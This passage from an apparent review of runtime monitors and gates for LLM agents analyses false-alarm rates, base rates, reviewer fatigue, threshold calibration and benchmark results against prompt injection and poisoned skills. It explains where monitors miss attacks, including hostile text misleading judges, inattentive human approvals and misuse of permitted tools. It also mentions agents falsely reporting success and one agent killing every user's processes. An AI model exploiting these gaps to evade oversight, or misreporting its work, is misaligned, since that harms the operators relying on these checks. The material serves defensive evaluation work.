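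The results are consistent with a test set of 400 runs, of which 337 failed and 63 succeeded. Based on the published rates, the monitor flagged 322 of the failures and about 53 of the successes. Cho and colleagues report that stopping flagged runs would save 68% of the remaining computation. Doing so would also stop more than four-fifths of the runs that were going to succeed.

They also tested the repetition rule alone at four thresholds. The last two columns are calculated from their results and the 84.3% failure rate.

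| Repetition threshold | Failing runs flagged | Precision | Successful runs flagged | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 72% | 1.02 |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 37% | 1.07 |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 10% | 1.13 |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% | 1.19 |

Cho and colleagues describe the loosest threshold as suitable for alerting a human operator, but at that setting the rule flags nearly three-quarters of successful runs. The two middle settings separate failing runs from successful ones much better. At a threshold of 0.917, for example, the rule is about four times as likely to flag a failing run as a successful one.

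The strictest threshold caught 11.3% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 successful runs, so it is the best candidate for stopping runs automatically. But the sample is small, and a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 4.6% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 63 runs.

Because precision can't exceed 100%, lift also has a maximum, which is 1.19 on these runs. A low lift can therefore mean that the detector is poor or that failure is very common, so the share of successful runs flagged is a more useful figure.

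The two-rule monitor gave mixed results on other tasks. Its lift was 1.27 on airline customer service and 0.95 on retail customer service, where the same number of randomly chosen runs would have included slightly more failures than the runs it flagged. On SWE-smith, another set of coding runs, it flagged every failure, but with a precision of 16.0% and a lift of 1.00, which is no better than random selection.

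Detection is difficult partly because repetition doesn't always indicate failure. Failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, successful runs contained more loops than failed ones, perhaps because exploring a site involves going back and forth. A company would need to check which pattern applies to its own agents before using repetition as a sign of trouble.

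### Failing at a task and doing harm

Failure and harm can each occur without the other. If the bank's interface is down, the invoice agent pays nobody and the company loses no money. If the agent pays every genuine invoice and one forged one, it finishes its work but loses the company 4,200 euros. A failure detector should flag the first run but has no basis for flagging the second.

Most results so far are about failure or disorder. If *AgentCap* counted each alert from the SWE-agent monitor as an anomaly, most agents would be in the sandbox after three runs, because their tasks are hard. An alert about likely failure is a reason to retry the task, give the agent more help or stop spending money on it. Quarantine makes sense if there is also some evidence of harm.

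Of the datasets Cho and colleagues used, only ATBench has safety labels. It contains 1,000 runs, about half safe and half unsafe. They trained a classifier on features from the automaton, including the surprise measures, and it reached an AUROC of 0.894. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is better evidence that the structure of a run can reveal harm. However, the classifier was trained with labelled unsafe runs and scored complete runs, and Cho and colleagues did not test the runtime monitor on ATBench.

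Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined whether detectors of actual hijacking still work on data from a different source than their training data. They trained several detectors on *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs, then tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo. In some AgentDrift runs, the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses to follow it, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising the text of an attack.

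None of the trained detectors did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Yet one of the designs reached 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested it on AgentDojo alone. They found that superficial cues, such as fixed phrases in the attacks, separate harmful runs from ordinary ones within each benchmark. GPT-4o also produced 81.3% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs, so a detector could have improved its score by recognising that model's typical behaviour.

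Unfamiliar tools also made detection harder. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and about 70% of the test runs used none of those 7. In a separate test, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names. Once fewer than about half the calls used familiar tools, the detectors that had ranked best began to rank worst. Hiding some tool names during training largely prevented this. A company that gives its invoice agent a new banking tool should therefore test the detector again before relying on it.

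A language-model judge transferred much better. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, receives the user's request and the agent's actions and assesses whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Without training on either benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. It compares the actions with the request instead of with past runs, so new tools are less of a problem. A good ranking is not enough for a gate, though. If attacks were rare, most alerts under the judge's published decision rule would still be false.

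Moving to a new kind of text can cause the same trouble as moving to a new benchmark. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors that look for planted instructions in what an agent reads. One of them, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in another agent benchmark. Other detectors flagged almost none. A detector's false-alarm rate on one agent benchmark predicted its rate on the other fairly well, but its results on ordinary text did not predict either rate.

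AgentDojo can also label an ordinary failure as a hijacking. Some of its attacks aim to stop the agent from working, and the benchmark counts these attacks as successful whenever the agent does not complete the user's task, even if it failed for an unrelated reason. This affects at most 101 of the 2,294 hijacked runs that Abbasi and colleagues used.

### A monitor that blocked both kinds of session equally

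In August 2026, a developer with a business in agent monitoring published results for his own system. The monitor blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of harmless sessions matched to them. Matching removes easy differences between the two groups. If all the harmful sessions had involved administering servers and all the harmless ones writing emails, a monitor that detected only server administration would have appeared to be excellent at detecting harm.

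Three rules caused most of the difficulty in telling harmful sessions from harmless ones. They flagged writing to system directories, running commands with administrator rights, and changing files that make a program start automatically. Both intruders and administrators do all three. The rule on administrator rights matched 33 harmful and 33 harmless sessions.

When the developer reduced the weight of these rules, the monitor blocked 4.7% of harmless sessions and 9.1% of harmful ones. He argues that this did not improve the monitor and only revealed that the rules had never detected harm. That slightly understates how well the remaining rules work, because a harmful session was now about twice as likely to be blocked as a harmless one, whereas before the two were almost equally likely. But the monitor still missed ten in eleven harmful sessions, so it can't be a company's main protection.

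He then tried declaring in advance which tools each agent could use and flagging departures from that list. This cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 41.7% to zero, but raised the share of harmful runs missed from 25.9% to 100%. In all 54 harmful runs, the agent had used only tools on its list to do the damage.

The invoice agent has the same problem. Its list must include the payment tool, which a fraudulent transfer also uses. A declared scope is still worth having because it stops the agent from deleting a database or creating new user accounts. But it is a fixed rule that limits damage, and its false-alarm rate doesn't measure how well it detects misuse of permitted tools. Limits on arguments, such as a list of approved accounts, can prevent some of that misuse.

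The developer also reconstructed ten agent runs from published reports of security incidents and tested his detectors on them. He describes his successes as nearly worthless because he wrote both the detectors and the test runs, and knew how each incident ended. In one reconstruction, the detectors contained 13 of 16 steps. Those 16 steps were only the decisions mentioned in the report, while the real incident involved about 17,600 actions, so the result does not mean that the monitor would have contained 81% of the attack.

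A self-built test like this can still show that a rule can trigger, which is worth checking given the earlier example of limits that no agent can reach. It can also provide good evidence of a weakness. All the detectors missed a scan of about 9,000 targets because each step resembled ordinary network activity and no rule covered the volume. A running count would have been more suitable. This miss is more informative than the steps the detectors caught, because the developer had every opportunity to make his detectors pass. But a self-built test can't provide a detection rate, because its author chooses which cases to include.

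To get stronger evidence, he published the detector, its threshold, the scoring rule and four predictions before the relevant incident transcripts were available, and promised to report the result either way. If he keeps to that plan, he can't adjust the detector after seeing the transcripts. He also admits that the paper behind the main comparison gives two different values for the same measure, so outside replication would be useful even for the negative results.

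### Recording what the evidence supports

Detectors usually reduce their findings to a score or an alarm, but *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a fuller record. The system it describes compares events with written expectations, for example that a clerk must approve any payment to a new account before the money leaves. For each expectation that is due, the system separately checks whether a matching event is on record and whether the logs were working well enough to have recorded one.

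| What the records contain | State of the expectation |
|---|---|
| A valid approval before the payment | Observed |
| No approval, although the approval log worked throughout | Unobserved |
| No approval, and the log was down for part of the time | Unknown |
| A reliable record that the payment went out before the approval | Violated |

If the result is "Unobserved", the clerk may still have approved the payment, perhaps by telephone, but the payment may also have been unsafe. A simpler monitor that looked only for signs of a violation would find none in the second and third cases and might treat both as clean. Under Brömme's rules, a broken log produces "Unknown", so an operator cannot mistake missing records for good behaviour.

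Records can also contradict each other. Suppose the agent reports that a transfer failed, but the gate's log shows that the request went out and the bank confirms receiving it. If the company's rules accept the gate and the bank as sufficient sources, the transfer counts as Observed, and the system reports the agent's contradictory account as a separate finding. Without such a rule, its state stays Unknown.

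Each finding also has separate fields for the strength of the evidence and the possible impact. A well-documented balance check outside working hours has strong evidence and almost no impact. A possible transfer of 100,000 euros to an unknown account, reported by one unreliable source, has weak evidence and a large impact. A single score could give both the same middling value, even though the first needs no action and the second needs an immediate telephone call. Brömme suggests sorting findings by impact and showing the strength of the evidence beside it.

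Brömme stresses that the strength of the evidence is not a probability, so the company would have to calibrate it before using it in the cost formulas for quarantine and denial. The proposal would also accept alerts from anomaly detectors and language-model judges, but only as claims with stated assumptions. A judge's opinion alone could not establish that an expectation had been met. Because hostile text can mislead a judge that reads it, Brömme also would not let the judge change the expectations, the stored evidence or the monitor's settings.

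Brömme proposes a design but reports no experiment. The system depends on people writing the right expectations, and it will miss harm that those expectations don't cover, such as a payment properly approved by a clerk who was deceived. If a company built it, the four states could at least make a trust score fairer. A gate could lower the score only for violations, hold a payment when the required approval is unobserved, and treat an unknown state as a logging fault that someone has to repair.

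## False alarms, base rates and the load on reviewers

A clerk has to check every payment the gate holds. If fraud is rare, nearly all of those payments will be genuine, even if the gate's detector is good. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why by applying Bayes' theorem to alarms on computer networks.

### The share of alarms that are real

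Let b be the base rate, d the gate's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The numerator is the share of all actions that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all actions that the gate flags, harmful or not.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the gate flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, would be real. Catching every harmful action would raise that share only to 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or 90 false alarms in the same million actions.

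Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of alarms are real. With one per 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and 2% of alarms are real. One security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring well before there were that many. He cited research on operators of power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, though nobody had tested this in intrusion detection.

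He also advised comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, and Beznosov (2012) repeats this in his lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*. By that measure, the gate with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 111 false alarms for every true alarm.

Benchmarks understate the share of alarms that are false because they contain so many failed runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on a set of runs in which 87% had failed. At a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, its combined detector catches 63% of failures. At those rates, 25% of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be real if 1% failed.

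### Actions, sessions and agents

What a company should count depends on what an alarm triggers. If the gate holds a single call, the company should count actions, because each false alarm requires one review. If an alarm halts the whole run, it should count sessions. If an alarm revokes an agent's credentials, it should count how many harmless agents lose them in a month.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured how much the unit matters. In the experiment, one agent repeatedly asked another for a secret, such as an access token, that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored each of the second agent's calls before the model wrote its output. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in conversations where nobody asked for the secret.

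On new conversations, the probe flagged 31 of 38 leaking calls. In conversations where the agent never gave in, the probe flagged 5.5% of calls. These conversations had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of them contained at least one flag, so a gate that halted the agent at any flag would have stopped most of them. A stricter threshold, chosen so that only about one in twenty of these conversations had a flag, caught 10 of the 38 leaks.

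In these tests, leaks made up 2% of all scored calls, and 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. If one call in 10,000 were a leak and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 0.15% of the flagged calls would be real leaks (calculated from the published rates).

The invoice agent's sessions have 200 actions each. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 1% per action, 87% of harmless sessions will have at least one. To keep that share at 5%, the rate per action would have to be about 0.026%.

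Counting by agent lets the gate wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* defines the base rate as the share of hackers among a system's users, and proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is hijacked, and a daily check flags 90% of hijacked agents and 1% of the others. An agent with one alarm has a 0.9% chance of being hijacked, and an agent with two independent alarms has a 45% chance.

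False alarms often aren't independent. An agent with an unusual but legitimate job may trigger the same alarm every day. Raghav's flags also clustered, since independent flags at the 5% rate would have appeared in 69% of the conversations without a leak. Waiting also gives a hijacked agent another day to act.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026 Snowflake, a cloud data company, published a review of 610 internal agent sessions that its detector of dangerous activity had flagged.

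| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if every unresolved case were real. Most false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector's confidence did little to separate these from real cases. Snowflake warned that the figures did not represent accuracy in production, because the detector had selected the sessions and the reviewers had used a conservative standard.

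Snowflake has since replaced the text, and the current version omits the 610-session review without correcting it or giving a reason. The figures are therefore still a record of that one review, but they don't describe the current product.

The new version reports a trial on about 12,000 runs by engineering staff, in which the detector flagged three people. Reviewers confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. One in three people can't be compared with 21 in 610 sessions, because Snowflake doesn't give the number of flagged runs.

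The later text puts more emphasis on context. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions by staff who test Snowflake's defences, the detector at first flagged every participant for risky activity. Once it accounted for what they had permission to test, it issued no alerts. Snowflake concludes that information about roles and authorisation can further reduce unnecessary alerts. This is plausible given how many of the 610 sessions were authorised work, but the company hasn't published a comparison of the same ordinary sessions with and without the added context.

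We can't tell from the 610 sessions how many harmful sessions the detector missed, because reviewers read only the flagged ones. The 21 confirmed cases could be nearly all the harmful sessions or a small fraction of them. Estimating misses requires checking sessions that the detector passed, which takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If one unflagged session in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers must read about 30,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding even one.

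For its later trial, Snowflake had three reasoning models label every run, including those the detector had passed, and sent people the runs where the labels differed. This takes much less human time. However, a harmful run that all three models label safe is not sent to a person this way, and Snowflake did not publish how many misses it found.

### From alarm rates to hours

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each with five sessions of 200 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. The agents then take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the gate flags nine of those ten. Each review takes five minutes.

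| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Share real | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 109 | 8% | 9 |
| 0.009% | 18 | 50% | 1.5 |

If a reviewer can check alarms for six hours a day, the first row requires 14 people. A company with one reviewer, who can check 72 alarms a day, would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06%.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) take the same approach in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They fix the share of harmless runs that a monitor may flag, then compare how many harmful runs each monitor catches within that limit. They avoid F1 because it changes with the share of harmful runs in the test. Their limit of 10% is generous, though. It would allow 50 false alarms among the 500 sessions in this example, which would take nearly 17 hours a day to read at 20 minutes each.

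Another option is to rank the runs by score and read as many as time allows. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on runs in which an agent might wrongly report success. Reading the top 10% of runs found 72% of the false reports, and half of the runs read were false alarms. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs contained a false report. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful, reading the top 10% would find at most one harmful run per 1,000 read, even with a perfect ranking.

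Ranking also fails if real and false alarms have similar scores. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and benchmark. In each combination, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were raised on safe runs, and no cut-off separated these from the real ones.

There is less direct evidence about how alert overload affects reviewers. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, that many are false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. These figures are second-hand, and burnout can have causes other than alerts.

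### Approval by habit

Permission prompts in coding agents provide better evidence of how closely users review requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or make a change. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more closely. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests if one in 10,000 were harmful.

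Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and differences between testers with shorter and longer sessions may explain some of the drop. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own at risk, and the company that ran the study sells the classifier. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

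A reviewer this inattentive adds little protection. Testers rejected 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had let through, so combining the classifier with human review would have caught 943 instead of 937. If the clerk missed 86.4% of fraudulent payments but never refused a genuine one, the quarantine band under the earlier cost formulas would narrow from between 0.0005 and 0.9 to between 0.0037 and 0.0052.

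Permission prompts can also lead people to turn off permission checks. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. A company can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by adding to the queue a few harmless cases that look fraudulent and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

### Setting a threshold from harmless runs

If the company knows how many alarms its reviewers can handle, it can choose a threshold to match. The standard method, conformal calibration, needs only harmless runs, but they must not have been used to train the detector.

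Suppose the company has 199 such runs and a false-alarm budget of 5% of runs. It records the highest score in each run, because a single high score is enough to raise an alarm, and sets the threshold at the 190th lowest of these maximums. If a new harmless run is like the old ones, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10 in 200 chance, or 5%, of exceeding the threshold. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this procedure for robots. In general, with n runs and a budget α, the threshold is the kth lowest maximum, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

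Smaller false-alarm budgets require more harmless runs to set the threshold. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, needs at least 1/α − 1 runs for a budget of α, which is 19 runs for 5% and 99 for 1%. With only 50 runs and a 1% budget, its threshold became infinite and it never intervened. A budget of one false alarm in 10,000 runs would require 9,999 harmless runs.

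The 5% is also an average over all the sets of runs the company might have collected. A particular threshold set from 199 runs will usually flag between 2% and 8% of harmless runs (calculated from the standard theory).

Calibrating a monitor's threshold controls false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor detects any failures. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds to keep false alarms within 10%, and 25 of its 48 tests produced no alarm on any run. The monitor sorted runs into only a few risk levels, and so many successful runs reached the highest level that the threshold had to be set above it. Its clearest success was on a customer-service benchmark, where it caught 83.7% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

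The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that a future harmless run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. It can fail in several ways:

- Raghav found that a threshold set on the probe's training conversations flagged 29% of new ones without a leak, when the target was about 5%.
- In *Recursive Governance*, a threshold based on comparing halves of a validation set flagged normal behaviour about 90% of the time instead of 5%. The live monitor compared the full set with a much smaller recent sample, which varies more.
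- *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a robot controller that makes a new plan when its uncertainty score is high. With a 10% budget, 15.6% of scores exceeded the threshold in ordinary runs, and 33.3% did when the controller acted on the scores. Its interventions had changed which situations it met.

A gate that holds calls can change an agent's behaviour in a similar way, for example by causing retries, so the company should collect its calibration runs with the gate switched on.

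A model update can change a detector's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold even if the detector still ranks inputs correctly. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) set probes to a 5% false-alarm rate and then updated the models they read. The false-alarm rate at the old threshold drifted, but AUROC would not have shown this because it measures only ranking, which was preserved. The remedy is to run stored harmless inputs through the updated model and choose a new threshold that reproduces the old decisions on them. This restores the intended rate only if the stored inputs come from the same population as those used to validate the old threshold, so the paper recommends checking the actual false-alarm rate after every update.

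A threshold that adjusts itself continuously would save that work, but *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that it can miss a slow fault, just as a moving baseline can, even while the alarm rate stays exactly on target.

### A cheap filter before a costly judge

Many gates use two stages to reduce false alarms and computation. A fast filter checks everything, and a slower judge checks only what it flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of a different safety system from 23% to about 1% this way.

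Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for each stage of the classifier that replaces permission prompts. The first stage, a filter, outputs a single token. The second, a judge, generates reasoning about the same input before deciding.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real harmful actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
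| Filter, then judge | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The judge cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms but also released about 11% of the harmful actions the filter had caught (calculated from the published rates). With only 52 harmful actions, the true miss rate of the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

For the company with 100,000 actions a day, the judge would reduce the false alarms from about 8,500 to about 400. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, only 2% of the remaining alarms would be real, and checking all of them by hand would still take 34 hours of reviewers' time a day. Anthropic avoids most of that work by returning each refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer way to do the task. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

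Even a perfect judge couldn't catch the 6.6% of harmful actions that the filter misses. The gate also lets the agent edit files inside the project without running either stage, so it can't stop harm done through those edits.

Anthropic doesn't report how much a single classifier tuned to 0.4% false alarms would miss, so it is also unclear how much the second stage improves on a stricter single threshold. Raghav made that kind of comparison for his probe, halting at most 5% of conversations without a leak. The probe alone caught 10 of 38 leaks, and the best combination with a second check on the same input caught 9.

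Results also depend heavily on the cases chosen. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test of Anthropic's gate on 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Across 253 actions, the gate missed 81.0% of the harmful ones and stopped 19.8% of the harmless ones. A language model labelled the actions, with some human checking. The gap between this miss rate and Anthropic's 17% is consistent with the company's finding that, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

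Reading the same transcript again won't always settle whether the user agreed. Raghav recommends sending flagged calls to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted output. In the invoice example, the clerk phones the paper supplier and learns whether the new account is genuine, which neither stage could establish from the transcript.

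## What whole gates achieved on benchmarks and in the incidents of 2026

A detector is only one part of a gate, and a permission rule may stop an attack that the detector misses. To test a complete gate, researchers run an agent through the same attacks with and without the gate, much as Du and colleagues did when they tested RATION.

### AgentCap on two benchmarks

*AgentCap*'s developers tested the gate on AgentDojo, with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones, and InjecAgent, with 1,054 attacked runs in which the attacker tries either to do direct harm or to extract data. InjecAgent has no harmless tasks, so they built 51 from its materials. They wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and user tasks, and froze them before the runs. The first two result columns give percentages without and then with the gate. The last column gives the net number of harmless tasks lost, calculated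 from the published rates.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0.0 | 75.7 → 75.0 | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 62.2 | 6 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0.0 | 73.0 → 65.4 | 3 of 51 |

The developers ran each condition once, so chance may explain some differences of only a few tasks, but the drop in attack success is far too large to be due to chance.

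The zeros for GPT-5.4 must be partly due to the model's own behaviour, because it ran under the same policies as GPT-4o, and those policies had gaps. With GPT-4o, some attacks succeeded because the policy did not protect an argument that the attacker chose, or because the attacker's value came from a field that the policy had not labelled as untrusted. Others only asked for a misleading reply, which a gate on tool calls can't stop.

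The attack success rates without a gate are also uncertain. In the RATION tests, attacks on an unprotected GPT-5.4 succeeded in 0.2% of AgentDojo runs, compared with 33.2% in AgentCap's tests. AgentCap's developers had switched off the model's reasoning, which may explain some of the gap, and the attacks may also have differed. A company whose agent already resists nearly all attacks would gain much less from the gate, which could still stop the agent from completing some harmless tasks.

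The comparison with Progent, another gate, suggests that careful policies are worth the effort. GPT-4o completed 74.9% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent. In that test, the agent's own model wrote Progent's policies at runtime, and they often allowed too few argument values, so they blocked legitimate calls. However, AgentCap requires someone to write and maintain a policy for each application.

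### ClawSentry and poisoned skills

Wang and colleagues tested the ClawSentry gateway against malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that outsiders write for agents. ClawSentry reviews a package before the agent first acts on it, then allows, defers or blocks each tool call. A person is supposed to review deferred calls, but nobody did in the tests, so ClawSentry blocked them all.

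The SkillsSafety benchmark combines ordinary tasks with poisoned packages in 155 cases. The table again gives percentages without and then with the gate.

| Coding agent and model | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.5 → 12.5 | 38.7 → 25.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8 → 15.0 | 42.6 → 30.1 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 33.5 → 12.4 | 37.4 → 23.1 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-2.7 | 34.2 → 9.1 | 20.6 → 15.6 |
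| Kimi CLI, Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7 → 10.2 | 31.0 → 16.3 |

Attack success fell by between 63% and 79% in relative terms, but the agents also completed between 24% and 47% fewer tasks.

Wang and colleagues took the figures for unprotected agents from the benchmark's publication and ran only the protected agents. They excluded runs that failed for technical reasons, which left 121 of the 155 cases for GLM-5.1. If the attack had succeeded in all 34 missing cases, which is unlikely, the attack success rate with protection would have been 31.6%, close to the 33.5% without it. They excluded at most eight cases from each of the other configurations.

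Results on a second benchmark, SkillInject, were similar. The success rate of attacks hidden in a legitimate task fell from 28–54% to 3–14%. The drop in task completion ranged from less than one percentage point for GPT-5.4 to 15 points for Kimi-K2.5.

ClawSentry rarely disrupted harmless work. Four configurations each attempted 58 clean tasks with clean skills, and the protected agents completed 98.7% of them. Unprotected agents had completed all of these tasks, so the set probably contained few difficult ones. The package review on its own wrongly rejected 4 of 53 clean packages with one reviewing model and 3 of 53 with another, though the main tests used neither model.

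Wang and colleagues ran 60 cases under four conditions with Codex and GPT-5.4 to find out why agents completed fewer tasks with poisoned skills. The agent completed 30 tasks with a clean skill, 26 with no skill, 19 with a poisoned skill and no gate, and 15 with a poisoned skill and the gate. Most of the loss therefore came from the poisoned skill, not the gate.

But an agent that ignored the package should have completed about 26 tasks, 11 more than the protected agent. Wang and colleagues explain that the package has already influenced the agent's plan by the time the gate denies an action. They also argue that refusing a package at first use keeps it from influencing the agent. Both can be true only if agents often read a package before the review blocks it. If so, reviewing packages before agents can read them might recover some of the lost work.

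### What the tests leave out by blocking deferred calls

Wang and colleagues call their completion rates a lower bound, since a human reviewer could approve some of the deferred calls. But a reviewer could also approve harmful ones, so attack success might be higher with people involved than in the tests. This is a realistic concern, because Anthropic's professional testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

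Across 300 runs, ClawSentry processed 8,310 events and made 1,150 requests to a reviewing model, or about four per run. Wang and colleagues don't report how many calls it deferred to a person, so the published counts don't show how much work human reviewers would have. They also don't report how long a review delayed a call.

On about 60 cases, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of runs when the gateway blocked the suspicious package, 10.5% when it warned the agent at runtime, and 24.6% when it only added a caution to the package's documentation. The difference between blocking and the runtime warning is about one successful attack. The written caution clearly did worse, probably because the attacker's own text in the same package can counteract it.

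### Errors and delay on single calls

Unlike these two tests, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reports error rates for individual calls. Its gate returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn (which lets the action run), block or review. Despite its name, AgentTrust keeps no trust score for an agent. It checks each action against 170 rules and can also send any action the rules do not block to a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V3 in this test. It then takes the more severe verdict.

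Yang wrote and labelled 300 test actions, of which 133 should be allowed and 129 blocked. The rest call for a warning.

| Gate | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 0.0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
| Rules and DeepSeek-V3 | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

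Adding the judge to the rules cut missed harmful actions from 7 to 1 and increased false alarms from 3 to 12. The judge alone missed fewer harmful actions than the rules alone, although Yang describes the rules as better on every measure.

The better choice depends on how often actions are harmful. Suppose these error rates applied to the invoice agent, a missed harmful action cost 10,000 euros, and each false alarm led to a 5-euro phone call. The judge would then pay for itself only if more than about one action in 1,400 were harmful. If each false alarm instead led to a wrongly refused invoice that cost 50 euros, the threshold would be about one in 140. At one harmful action in 10,000, the rules alone would be cheaper in both cases.

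In a session of 200 calls, the rules would add about a third of a second of delay, and the judge would add about five minutes. AgentCap's permission checks each take less than 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible.

These error rates probably understate how often the gate errs, because Yang developed the rules using the same 300 actions. On 630 further actions, the rules missed 22 of 344 harmful ones and flagged 4 of 188 harmless ones. This is better evidence, but Yang wrote these actions too and added rules after finding some that the gate got wrong. By default, AgentTrust allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, so the miss rate on unfamiliar tools could be much higher.

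### Which parts did the work

None of the three sets of tests shows what a trust threshold adds. AgentCap isolated other parts of the gate in five small scenarios, covering limited permissions, the order of steps and origin of arguments, delegation between agents, and forbidden combinations of permissions. The gate blocked every unauthorised attempt. But the paper never tested the gate without the trust score. It did vary the score's settings, but it counted the anomalies needed to sandbox an agent, not the attacks prevented.

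The benchmark runs were also badly suited to testing a long record, because scores presumably reset with each task, leaving only a few calls of history. If an agent's score had carried over between attacked tasks, three refusals in a row would have put it in the sandbox, and it could hardly have gone on to complete 75% of the tasks.

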